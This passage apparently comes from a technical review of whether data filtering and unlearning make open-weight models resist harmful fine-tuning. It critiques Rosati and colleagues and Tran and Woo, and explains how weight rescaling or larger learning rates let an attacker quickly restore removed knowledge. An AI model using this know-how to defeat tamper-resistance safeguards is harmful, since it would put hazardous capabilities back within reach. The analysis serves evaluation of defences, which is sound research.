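Before rescaling, the filtered model finished about 10 points behind the unfiltered one on the training questions. With α = 8, the filtered model caught up, scoring 69.3% to the unfiltered model's 68.9%. When the unfiltered model was slowed instead, it looked more resistant than the filtered model at its original scale.

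Rosati and colleagues say early on that the filtered models' resistance is simply an artefact of how their weights are scaled. Their later conclusion, limited to these runs and this budget, is better supported. On held-out questions, the gap shrank from 14.7 points to 6.0. With only 100 questions and three runs, a 6-point gap could be due to chance, so the test doesn't settle whether filtering still helped.

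The comparison also favours their argument because they sped up the filtered model but not the unfiltered one, although an attacker could rescale either. A fair test would find the best scale for each and compare the results.

The slowed unfiltered model is a weak example of resistance. O'Brien and colleagues measured its accuracy at 52.8% before any attack, and rescaling doesn't change its answers. If its accuracy is similar on the 100 held-out questions, fine-tuning lowered it by about 10 points, and an attacker would do better to use the model without fine-tuning.

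The attack was also much shorter than the original, at 293 steps instead of 10,000, and it trained the model on multiple-choice questions instead of scientific papers. O'Brien and colleagues had found that other models could answer almost a third of these questions without reading them, so the filtered model may have gained some of its accuracy by learning how to guess. The test shows that an attacker can make a filtered model learn faster with almost no extra effort, but not that the filtered models would have failed to resist the longer attack.

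### What a guarantee would have to constrain

Rosati and colleagues accept that filtering or unlearning can slow an attack in practice, but they argue that a guarantee of slow recovery has to limit how much progress an attacker can make at each step. That limit would have to hold for every learning rate and optimiser the guarantee allows, and for every rescaling the attacker could apply first. It would also have to hold throughout the attack, because a network's response to training changes as its weights change.

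Their own analysis instead gives an upper bound on the number of steps recovery takes. It holds under certain conditions on the loss, which ensure that each step removes at least a fixed share of the remaining error. Such a bound can show that a safeguard is weak, but showing that one is strong would require a lower bound.

Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, run into the same problem. They measure resistance by the area under the curve of the model's error on the forgotten data during relearning:

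RCD = ∫ [error after t steps − error of a fully relearned model] dt

The relearning convergence delay (RCD) is large if the model starts with a high error or improves slowly. For gradient descent on a convex loss, which has a single valley, they prove that

0 ≤ RCD ≤ (λ_max/λ_min) × (loss now − lowest possible loss)

Here λ_max and λ_min are the largest and smallest curvatures of the loss, and their ratio is called the condition number. A high condition number means the loss is steep in some directions and nearly flat in others, which usually makes gradient descent slow.

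Their unlearning method therefore aims to raise both factors. It increases the loss on the forget set and, at each step, shrinks the weights slightly and adds random noise, while ordinary training on the retain set protects the model's other abilities. Tran and Woo report strong resistance to relearning in image classification and image generation. But in their theory, raising the two factors raises only the upper limit on RCD. The lower limit stays at zero, so a model with a very high condition number could still relearn quickly. A neural network's loss is also not convex.

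An attacker can sometimes remove a high condition number by rescaling parameters. Take the loss ½(100u² + v²), whose curvatures are 100 and 1. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 1/100 brings u to zero in one step, but it shrinks v by only 1% per step and needs 459 steps to shrink it by 99%. If the attacker measures v in units ten times as large, both curvatures become 100, and one step brings both u and v to zero. A real network allows only some rescalings without changing its outputs, but an attacker can get a similar effect from an optimiser that takes larger steps in flat directions.

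In a simple case of this from the Pythia experiment, Rosati and colleagues shrank the inputs to the zeroed layer to 1% of their size, and accuracy stayed below 70% for all 500 steps. Raising the learning rate by a factor of 10,000 would exactly restore the fast attack. A defence based on slow convergence therefore depends on the attacker not changing the learning rate, which nobody can enforce once the attacker has downloaded the weights.

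*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* is similarly cautious about slowing harmful fine-tuning. It says its results may rule out some approaches to protecting open-weight models, and it describes cryptographic methods and changes to the model's architecture as more promising.
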